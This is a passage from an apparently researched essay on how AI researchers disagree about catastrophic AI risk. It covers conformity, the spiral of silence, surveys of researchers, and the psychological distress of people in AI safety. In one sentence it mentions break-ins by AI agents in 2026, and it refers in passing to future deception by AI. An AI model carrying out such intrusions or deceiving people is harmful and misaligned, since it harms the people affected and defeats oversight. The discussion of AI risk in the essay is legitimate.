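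So the worried researcher has no strong independent reason to think either side is better placed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people in this position should plausibly respond as they would to a peer. That favours lowering her estimate substantially from 30%, perhaps to between 13% and 17.5%. Going all the way to 5% would make sense only if she had good reason to think her colleagues' judgement was clearly better than her own.

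### Belief and precaution

Deciding what to believe doesn't settle what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor who must choose between surgery and medication for a patient. Her colleagues agree that it is a tie, so she can suspend judgement about which is better, but she still has to choose, because every day she spends thinking is a day without surgery. Governments and AI companies are in the same position, since carrying on as before is also a decision.

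Christensen uses an example of two doctors to show that disagreement matters more when acting has serious drawbacks. From the same evidence, one doctor is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other is 35% confident. If the first admits that his colleague's estimate is just as reasonable, he can hardly justify the pain by saying that he happened to reach a different one. A worried researcher who wants expensive restrictions on AI faces the same problem. She needs either a reason to think her colleagues' estimate is worse than hers, or an argument for the restrictions that holds even if the risk is lower than she thinks.

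Often there is such a case, because a small probability of a very large loss can justify precaution. Suppose a measure would remove a fraction r of a risk with probability p and loss L. By a simple calculation of expected value, it is worth its cost C if

p × r × L > C.

If a researcher defers to colleagues and lowers their estimate of extinction risk from 30% to 5%, the expected benefit of a measure to reduce that risk becomes six times smaller. A measure whose expected benefit was ten times its cost at 30% is still worth taking at 5%, but one whose expected benefit was three times its cost is not. Cutting a 5% risk of extinction by a tenth, to 4.5%, would still save 40 million lives on average.

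Critics object that this reasoning seems to justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a large enough loss, even if the loss is extremely unlikely. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless someone hands over their wallet. The story is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number big enough to outweigh the doubt. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, since there is some chance that halting AI would deprive humanity of the technology it needs to survive a future pandemic.

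This objection is strong against someone who gives catastrophe one chance in a billion and still demands drastic action, but much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 5%, or even 1%. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. But the critics are right that the size of the loss isn't enough to justify a measure. The measure also has to reduce the risk by more than a token amount, and its own dangers have to be counted. Safety research and testing meet that standard much more easily than a complete halt to AI development, which would also delay whatever good the technology could do.

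## Ridicule, career cost and silence about AI risk

A researcher who expects her colleagues to laugh at her worries about AI may say less than she believes, and over time she may also come to believe what they say. Psychologists call outward agreement "public compliance" and a real change of mind "private acceptance". *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* traces both ideas to mid-twentieth-century experiments.

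### One person against a unanimous group

The best-known of these are Solomon Asch's, from the 1950s. Asch put one volunteer in a room with six to eight people who were secretly working for him, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. On certain trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that the 123 volunteers answered wrongly on 36.8% of these trials.

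About three quarters of Asch's volunteers gave in to the group's wrong answer at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that people usually report only this result, even though most answers on those trials were correct and a notable minority of volunteers never gave in. Asch also reported in 1955 that volunteers went wrong only about a quarter as often when one other person in the group gave the right answers.

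The effect has held up fairly well. Across 44 close replications, the average error rate was 25%. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. On political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, the conformity rate was 38%. Intelligence and self-esteem didn't convincingly predict who conformed, so there is little reason to think intelligent people are immune.

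Judging the danger from AI is harder than judging the length of a line, though. Franzen and Mader describe a study of 90 people by Baron and colleagues in which a cash prize roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. That makes sense if people have more than one reason to follow a group. *Making better decisions in groups* distinguishes the desire to fit in from the belief that others know better. Following people who may know better can be reasonable, and the conciliatory view of disagreement recommends it. A worried researcher who lowers her estimate of the risk after lunch with her colleagues may not be able to tell whether she did so to fit in or because she thinks they know better.

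Discussion probably changes people's opinions more than reading does. Mallinson and Hatemi asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. People may also conform more to members of their own group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian version of Asch's experiment that found this. Both studies were small. Most of this research also put strangers together for less than an hour, whereas a researcher will still have the same colleagues next year, and they may review her papers.

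### How silence can spread

According to the spiral of silence hypothesis, when many people face this pressure at once, those who think their view is unpopular speak less. Others who share the view then hear it less often, conclude that hardly anyone holds it and become quieter themselves.

*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and expressing a political opinion. That accounts for about 1% of the differences in how much people speak. The correlation was no weaker online. When people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly, it was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the differences. Colleagues may be more like neighbours than strangers in this respect, but these studies were about politics, and the effect could be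 stronger or weaker among scientists.

People can fall silent because they believe they are in a minority, whether or not they are right. In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group privately hold a view, but each believes that few others do. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. The students typically rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, so as a group they overestimated how comfortable others were. Over time, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not.

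### What AI researchers think of other people's fears

A worried researcher has some reason to expect a cool reception. ESPAI asked to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report the answers of 671 researchers in 2023, along with those from the year before:

| Due to misunderstandings | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
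| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

In 2023, 55% of respondents attributed these concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding. But the question did not specify whose concerns or which risks. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. A researcher can believe that the public gets its fears from films and still respect a colleague who has read the literature.

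A respondent who gave this answer may still see danger. In the same survey, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the 671 were typical of the whole sample, at least 13% of them must have held both views. A worried researcher who hears a colleague with both views say that people misunderstand AI could easily mistake him for a sceptic.

### Testimony from before 2023

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, describes the stigma in detail in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. He started a master's degree at the university in 2013, already worried that AI could cause human extinction. Over drinks, a labmate asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He writes that almost everyone he talked to about the subject in those early years mocked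 him or accused him of fear-mongering.

Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, was then a sceptic. When Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject into the news, Bengio attributed the fears to people reading too much science fiction and sent the research group a radio interview in which he played them down. Krueger, then a master's student, objected on the mailing list. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. This is evidence that the group disagreed with Krueger, but also that Bengio was willing to discuss the matter with him.

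Seniority didn't guarantee a hearing. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. According to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, deep learning researchers dismissed him as representing "good old-fashioned AI", the approach theirs had displaced. They may have honestly doubted that his expertise applied to the new methods, but dismissing him was also a convenient way to avoid his argument.

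Krueger says the tone changed around 2016, after a widely read paper on concrete safety problems and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own work. He felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs. Some of them may simply have been uninterested in his work.

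The strongest claim is about careers. Krueger told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He gave the committee no example of anyone who had lost a job or had a paper rejected for this reason, and his own career went well although he raised the subject at every opportunity. He could still be right, because people who kept quiet or left the field are less likely to write about it, and fear can silence people even if nobody is punished. But his testimony is one man's recollection, years later, of a dispute in which he took a side, and it is much better evidence of ridicule and fear than of career damage.

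Labels may discourage moderate researchers in particular. "Doomer" was not yet in use when Krueger argued with his research group, but it has since become common enough for him to put it in his title. Dietterich used "AI-doomer" to describe the perspective of the ESPAI questions. The word describes someone who puts the risk at 99%, but it is easily applied to someone who puts it at 10%, which gives people with moderate estimates a reason to avoid the subject. Andrew Ng's famous comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars probably had a similar effect, although he was making a real argument about timing. People who take the risk seriously also express contempt for the other side. Krueger writes that the arguments against worrying have been of low quality for more than a decade.

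### After prominent scientists spoke up

*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) recounts that at the end of March 2023 the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter at a question about whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Two months later, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed the statement on extinction risk, which Krueger says he initiated. Krueger told the Canadian committee that 2023 was "a watershed moment".

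Asch's result about allies suggests how such a statement could work. A doctoral student who raised the subject in June 2023 could point to two Turing Award winners who agreed that the risk deserved attention, which would have made it harder for a colleague to call the idea ignorant. However, ChatGPT had come out six months before the statement and GPT-4 two months before. Researchers who became more willing to talk may have been reacting to the technology, as some signatories evidently were. Nobody can say how much of the change the signatures caused.

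The change was also uneven. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until progress no longer needs people. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas among academics risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

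Researchers at the leading AI companies described open discussion of AI risk. One said that colleagues talked about it at work even if they didn't believe in AGI, and that company leaders encouraged this, whereas academics felt they would lose funding for doing so. Another was impressed that company leaders raised the worries themselves.

These interviews are the best recent evidence that stigma continued after 2023, but they are limited. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of the claims about academia came from people who had left it for a company. The interviews were about an intelligence explosion, and a researcher could find that idea absurd while still fearing other routes to catastrophe. Krueger is a co-author, so the study isn't fully independent of his memoir.

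If the pattern is real, it probably reflects what people feel free to say as well as what they believe. In ESPAI, academics and people in industry gave the same median probability of extinction. But most industry researchers don't work at the few leading companies, where opinion may be quite different.

By 2026 Krueger felt that concern about AI risk was finally going mainstream, but in the second part of *Diary of a Doomer* he adds that "it's also felt this way before" and that some people are still openly hostile. Survey evidence fits his impression that concern is spreading. In November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, a view that would have sounded very odd in Krueger's lab in 2013. However, researchers risk much less by giving this view in a survey than by telling it to a head of department.

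### Pressure to be more worried

In a group where most people expect catastrophe, the doubter is the lone dissenter. This describes AI safety organisations and, to some extent, the leading AI companies. Participants interviewed by Field and colleagues generally said that their coworkers thought much as they did. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to join them. More sceptical participants said that these companies have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, because they answer to investors rather than reviewers.

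Ng's theory that praise leads people to give ever stronger warnings would apply most in these circles, where a high estimate can seem to show courage or an understanding of the problem. Attendees of one event on existential risk disagreed about whether a similar effect had influenced a survey there. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety*, one commenter said that widely read memos by high-status people had promoted a particular threat, takeovers by humans using AI, and that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment". Another participant conceded that some attendees had read the memos before answering, but doubted that the memos had influenced the results so strongly. Surveying a random half of the attendees before they received any memos would have settled the question.

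Doubters also report worries about their careers. One of two critics of the field's research methods wrote in a forum post, *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, that academics "should never have to worry about future career prospects" because they disagree with funders. The two had gone through 28 versions of their paper and consulted at least 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they were likely to be sceptical of its arguments. A few funders with similar views have paid for much of the work on existential risk, so a young researcher who annoys one of them may have few others to turn to. Like Krueger's testimony, though, the remark is evidence of a fear and doesn't establish how often funders punish anyone.

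Some people make the opposite complaint, that the safety community isn't pessimistic enough. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* accuses the community of "managed pessimism", which stops short of anything that might threaten funding or technical progress. The paper is an opinion piece and offers little evidence. But both complaints could be true if the community rewards risk estimates within a range, say 10% to 50%, and looks down on people whose estimates are far above or below it.

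People who build AI could also face pressure. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* argues that the public may come to see AI development as morally tainted. An engineer at an AI company might then find it easier to tell friends she is worried about the technology than to tell them she is proud of it.

The clearest evidence that people misjudge their colleagues comes from inside AI safety. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking whether they agreed with various statements and whether they thought the community agreed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but believed that the community did. They also wrongly thought that their colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable.

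The respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much the community values high intelligence as the quality that makes someone effective, and underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic and the ability to work with others. A newcomer may therefore try to impress people with her intelligence when they would respect her more for working hard. Valuing hard work could also create pressure if everyone competes to work the longest hours.

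Berg and colleagues recruited almost all their participants through LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, so their sample may not be typical. The mistake about AGI is still a plausible case of pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who privately expects AGI in fifteen years might keep quiet because she thinks everyone else expects it in four, and her silence would help keep the others mistaken. But the survey didn't ask whether people had kept quiet, and someone can be wrong about when AGI will arrive without being wrong about how dangerous it will be.

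### Whether researchers misjudge each other about catastrophe

If their survey answers are sincere, machine-learning researchers show surprisingly little public concern about AI risk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls the concern they show on social media and in mainstream venues "wildly out of step" with the fact that half of them give existential catastrophe at least a 10% chance. Fear of ridicule is one possible reason for the gap. A commenter objected that the post assumes cautious people share its view of the world and merely fail to act on it properly. Many scientists have little patience for speculative arguments, and they may write down 10% when asked for a number in a survey without thinking the estimate is worth stating publicly or acting on.

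Another possible explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers believe. In the 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), 36% called a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, also asked the 327 respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. In a longer 2022 version of the paper, Michael and colleagues explain why wrong guesses matter. For example, a researcher early in her career may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she believes that the community doesn't value it and reviewers would reject her work.

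| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
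| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

Respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on several controversies. Two thirds thought most research in their own field was dubious, but on average respondents guessed that fewer than half of their colleagues thought so. But their average guess of how many colleagues were concerned about catastrophe was almost exactly right. If worried NLP researchers kept quiet in 2022, it probably wasn't because the field as a whole underestimated how many people shared their concern.

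The accuracy may be partly luck. Across the survey's 32 statements of this type, average guesses stayed between 35% and 73%, while true agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Michael and colleagues note that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and the true figure of 36% is close to where such guesses fall. The average can also be accurate when individual guesses are far off. Over the whole survey, even the most accurate group was off by 18.5 points on average, and people who felt completely confident were the least accurate, at 20.9 points. Some worried researchers may therefore have felt far more alone than they were, while other people may have overestimated how many were worried.

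The survey had a low response rate, and more than a third of the respondents heard about it on Twitter, where people may have been unusually well informed about the debate. All of them answered before ChatGPT came out, and nobody asked them what they were willing to say in public. The idea that pluralistic ignorance keeps AI researchers quiet about extinction today is therefore still a hypothesis, and the closest evidence counts slightly against it.

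A survey could test this fairly cheaply. It would go to a random sample of authors at the main machine-learning conferences, with an invitation that doesn't mention risk, and ask each person anonymously for

- her own probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment
- the share of other respondents she thinks will give at least 10%, with a prize for the best guesses
- whether she has told colleagues her view in the past year, and if not, why not.

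Suppose 45% of respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher, and all respondents guess what that share is. If the average guess is 43%, respondents judge their colleagues' views accurately, and those who stay silent must have other reasons. If the average guess is 20%, pluralistic ignorance is likely, because a habit of guessing near the middle would have raised the average. The next step would be to check whether the worried respondents who guessed lowest had also said the least about the risk. Comparing universities with AI companies and safety organisations would show whether people underestimate their colleagues' concern in some places and overestimate it in others.

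Even then, silence might cause the low guesses rather than result from them, since people who never raise a subject don't find out what others think of it. To test which is true, the organisers could tell a random half of the respondents the true figure and ask everyone six months later whether they had spoken about the risk. If the informed half had spoken more, correcting the mistake would have helped. If both halves had spoken equally little, the more likely explanations would be real harm to their careers from speaking, or a lack of interest in talking about it.

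## Personal and clinical accounts of distress

Some researchers have described what it is like to believe that AI might kill everyone. One of them is Bengio, who in 2014 attributed such fears to reading too much science fiction. In 2023 he was among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe.

### How Bengio changed his mind

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies saying this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society, and he wrote the essay to explain what he meant.

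Bengio had known the argument that AI could be dangerous since 2019, when he read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication. He understood it intellectually, he writes, but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He continued his research and still felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way". He also had reasons not to worry, which were common in his field. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel like a threat, and it seemed hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody could yet describe.

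When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical, because he hadn't expected it to largely master language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent more than two years on a new method that might give neural networks this kind of reasoning, so the missing ability could be close. He brought his forecast of human-level AI forward, signed an open letter calling for more caution and read more about AI safety. He concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable and that he had been helping to build one.

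This was painful because it made him question the value of his work and his own worth. He told Time it was like thinking you had done the right thing all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone. It took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He thought a lot about his grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay, and on some days he wished he could dismiss these thoughts.

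Bengio suspects that many colleagues brush away their worries about AI. Most people want to see themselves as good, and that self-image gives them the energy to work. A researcher who starts to suspect that the work is dangerous will therefore be drawn to reassuring arguments. This might explain why rational colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly about the risk.

His own story only partly supports the theory, because both the evidence and his feelings changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019, someone who sincerely expected human-level AI to take a hundred years had good reason to be calm. The theory also predicts that people who have invested most in AI will be the least worried, but Gates's interviews showed no sign of this.

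The theory also applies in reverse, since someone who has given up a well-paid job over the danger from AI might find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Bengio accepts that worried people are biased, and writes that cognitive biases are most likely still affecting his own thinking. He asks people with strong positions on either side, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He thinks being certain of doom is as closed-minded as ridiculing the idea as science fiction.

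Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that worried people stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025, with AGI still just around the corner. Valentine cites a friend's comparison with a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats. Choosing the date in advance is sensible, but the condition is vague enough that people could dispute whether it has been met. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have arguably changed the situation already.

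### Six problems that a psychotherapist describes

In 2023 Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, described six problems he had noticed among them. He illustrated each with a sketch of a person but did not say how closely the sketches follow real clients.

- Everything except AI seems pointless. Someone who expects AGI to bring either extinction or utopia can't see why any other work matters. In the sketch, an engineer quits a company that fights ageing and wonders whether it is worth exercising, or even flossing.
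- People feel they have no control. Nobody knows whether AGI will take one year or five, or whether anyone can make it safe. An anxious woman sees a therapist who treats her fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious.
- They feel alienated. AI safety has taken over a researcher's life, but he lives far from the places where others work on it. His relatives are mildly curious and then lose interest.
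- They burn out. A student who thinks nothing matters as much as AI safety neglects the rest of his life until he can't work, and then becomes depressed because he can't.
- They think they aren't good enough. A graduate finds everyone in the field intimidatingly talented, applies for jobs that attract dozens of people, collects rejections and ends up working elsewhere because he has bills to pay.
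- They wonder whether they are overreacting. A computer scientist in academia finds the arguments for existential risk solid, but many leading scientists aren't worried and regard "doomers" as weirdos. Under this social pressure she sometimes thinks the problem may not be so serious.

The computer scientist's doubts aren't necessarily a psychological problem. On the conciliatory view of disagreement, she should become less confident when capable colleagues disagree with her. A therapist can't easily tell whether the scientist is giving in to pressure or weighing evidence, and the scientist herself may not know.

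A reader who had no involvement in AI safety but claimed to have all of these problems asked whether they were specific to the field. Ivanov answered that they weren't, but that he saw them far more often in his clients from AI safety than in his other clients.

Ivanov's comparison is informal and he gives no numbers. Case reports can show that a problem exists and suggest how it develops, but without a denominator they can't show how common it is. Suppose a field has 1,000 people and 20% are burnt out, the same rate as in other demanding jobs. A therapist known for treating them might see 30 of those 200, and none of the 800 who were fine. All 30 would talk about AI, because it is their job, and the therapist could easily conclude that AI was the cause. Finding out whether AI safety is worse than other work would require a comparison group, such as doctoral students of the same age who work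 equally long hours on something else.

Ivanov also offers therapy to the people he writes about. That gives him experience few others have, but it gives him a stake in their problems being distinctive.

### Newer accounts from therapists and AI companies

By October 2026, more therapists were hearing about AI from their clients. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites a Silicon Valley therapist who told The New York Times that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, even with clients who don't work in technology. Coleman expects the number of anxious clients to rise exponentially, but gives no count. "AI anxiety" can also include worries about losing a job, so these reports are little help in estimating how many people fear extinction.

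*Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026) describes, from a clinician's side, the problem in Ivanov's story about the unhelpful therapist. People who work in AI spend their first few sessions explaining what they do, and researchers told Ramaiz that this left them with a sense of disconnect. The post is partly an advertisement for a free course for therapists, but the two clinicians independently describe much the same difficulty.

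According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote in February, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests the gap Bengio described between knowing an argument and feeling its force. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic that week, evidently for broader reasons than the news coverage suggested when it treated his departure as another warning about AI. The Independent quotes his statement that the threat was "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises.

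The most public case was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports what he then told the BBC about his former colleagues.

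Coxon gave up shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of how his colleagues felt. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race". If he is right, understanding the danger doesn't necessarily lead people to stop. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

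### Savings, careers and crossing the road

A few people have made visible changes to their lives. Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares of MIRI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety were not saving for retirement.

People who stop saving because of what they expect from AI may be calm rather than despairing. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told his followers that he sometimes hears from people who have stopped saving because they expect AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years. According to The Decoder, he also hears from people who have stopped because they expect AI to make everyone rich. Soares had not given up. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* describes him as much more focused on raising awareness than on research, with a book due the following month.

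In October 2026, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* reported from a picnic in a park the organiser chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A couple of dozen people came to talk about AI risk. One had turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship at an AI safety organisation for a third of that. Another was questioning her plans for a doctorate. A third had started crossing the road while cars were still coming. He reckoned that saving ten seconds was worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit, but that it wouldn't be if he had much more time left.

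His arithmetic is consistent if being hit means dying. Someone with a billion seconds (about 32 years) left to live loses ten seconds on average by taking a one in 100 million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left would lose about 16 seconds on average to save ten, and someone with five years left would lose less than two. But the odds are his own guess. If stepping out in front of cars is a hundred times as dangerous as he thinks, the habit is only worthwhile for someone who expects to die within four months. A confident forecast of doom can therefore put a person in danger long before anyone knows whether it was right.

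Everyone the reporter interviewed felt that their plans had become urgent, which is unsurprising in people who spend a Sunday afternoon discussing the end of civilisation. Reporters are less likely to write about researchers who hold the same beliefs but still save for retirement and stop at red lights, so nobody knows how typical the interviewees' choices are.

### Five sources of distress

The accounts describe at least five different things that can make a worried researcher unhappy.

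| Source of distress | Accounts that support it |
|---|---|
| The feared outcome | Bengio on his grandchild; Ivanov on pointlessness and lack of control; Pham's and Coxon's public statements |
| Being disbelieved by friends and colleagues | Ivanov on alienation and on the unhelpful therapist; Ramaiz on disconnect; Krueger's memoir |
| Doubt about one's own judgement | Ivanov on the academic who wonders whether she is overreacting |
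| Guilt or responsibility | Bengio on his life's work |
| Ordinary work strain | Ivanov on burnout and on rejected applicants |

A researcher's distress may come from being disbelieved or from fear of the risk itself, and easing one can worsen the other. If every sceptic became convinced of the risk, a lonely researcher would feel less lonely but have more reason to be frightened. Some staff at Anthropic seem to be in roughly that position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when Coxon's post appeared, Evan Hubinger replied publicly that he and others at the company did worry about AI killing everyone. Disbelief is unlikely to be the main source of distress for someone who works among such people.

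Disbelief also takes different forms. Krueger described open mockery and fear for careers, while the relatives in Ivanov's sketch are friendly but don't care very much. Their indifference may still hurt, because the researcher thinks they are all in danger. One person who replied to Ivanov, however, was pleasantly surprised by how receptive people outside technology were when the subject came up naturally.

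Distress from self-doubt has the least evidence behind it, only one sketch. Doubt could also be a comfort, since a researcher who thinks her sceptical colleagues may be right has some reason to worry less, and Bengio recommends accepting that one may be wrong. Doubt is probably most distressing when she can't settle on an answer or takes her wavering as a sign of cowardice.

Guilt has the best first-hand evidence, because Bengio describes his own in detail and under his own name. People who helped make AI powerful have the clearest reason to feel it, and Hinton has said that he regretted his life's work. A safety researcher who never built such systems has less to regret, but may feel guilty about not working hard enough. One parent who replied to Ivanov learned about the risk after having a second child and felt responsible for what the children might suffer.

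Work strain is the hardest cause of distress to separate from the others. Long hours, scarce jobs and constant comparison with brilliant people make doctoral students and junior doctors miserable too. AI safety researchers also have a reason never to stop working, since an evening off can seem trivial next to human extinction. In September 2026 the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times relayed a Financial Times report that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, had taken leave because of mental health difficulties. Those difficulties could have come from what they had learned about the models, the pace of the work or trouble at home.

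Some of the distress is also older than the worry about AI. In November 2026, a newcomer to the field who lives far from its main networks wrote about having had low self-esteem and depressive feelings for many years. The newcomer had repeatedly mistaken these for a lack of discipline, and had put off writing about them for about six months because powerful AI seemed so near. Someone who believes there is little time left may also put off getting help.

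### Whether warnings cause despair

The Decoder reports that members of an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development described months of grief, panic about their families, and trouble sleeping and eating. Responding to their messages, LeCun and Chollet blamed the warnings about AI for this distress. LeCun, then at Meta, argued that prophecies of doom make people feel helpless, so that they "just get depressed and give up" instead of looking for solutions. Chollet called the groups that spread such prophecies cults that drive normal people to crazy beliefs and behaviour.

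The messages are better evidence of the distress LeCun described than of his claim that people give up. The people who wrote them were clearly suffering, but they had also joined a campaign. LeCun himself complained that a small number of radicals had too much influence on politicians. He may be right that most frightened people do nothing while a few become activists, but nobody has counted how many do each.

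Other accounts also describe people who became more active. Bengio told Time that the real question was what he could do to reduce the risks, even if he couldn't eliminate them, and he planned to move towards technical safety research. The organiser of the San Francisco picnic told Marketplace that he felt like a night watchman and wanted fear to lead to skilful action. The burnt-out student in Ivanov's sketch stopped working because he had worked too much, not because he had lost hope. Reporters will tend to meet active people, though, because people who are paralysed rarely organise events or give interviews.

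The warnings probably frighten some people, as serious warnings generally do, but anxious people may also seek out alarming forecasts and read far more of them than others would. Researchers could separate these two explanations for the distress by adapting Field's experiment, in which each person read a randomly chosen passage, and measuring participants' mood and plans over the following weeks. Participants would have to consent knowing that the passage might upset them.

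Even clear proof that warnings cause depression wouldn't show that the warnings are false. A cancer diagnosis makes many patients depressed, but doctors don't change the diagnosis for that reason. LeCun accepts this, saying that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it causes fear. The harm should, however, affect how people give warnings. Specialists' estimates range from a few per cent to above 90%, so telling a twenty-year-old that death within a decade is certain causes distress that the evidence doesn't justify.

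The fear of Coxon's former colleagues doesn't prove that they are in danger, and it adds little evidence beyond their reasons for it.

Critics sometimes treat a researcher's fear as a reason to disbelieve them. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and accuses him of "huffing the fumes" of the factory in the title. Hamiel also promises to answer Coxon's statements directly, and those answers are what could show that Coxon is wrong. A person's state of mind can still be relevant. In Christensen's restaurant example, a friend's tiredness is a good reason to give less weight to their sum, and panic could likewise make a researcher's estimate less reliable. But this only weakens the estimate as testimony, not any argument the researcher makes.

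Another complaint is that fear of extinction takes attention away from other harms that deserve it. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, relays a similar criticism from the journalist Alex Reisner, who at the NeurIPS conference heard Bengio discuss future deception by AI without mentioning that fake videos already affect public debate. At the same conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said she kept hearing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction, but hardly ever harms like chatbot addiction.

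Despite Landymore's headline, the article mostly covers what prominent people talked about and contains little evidence that researchers live in fear. The criticism may be fair to the speeches, but it doesn't fit the wider field well, because very few researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

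## Surveys of psychological strain among people working on AI risk, and what helps

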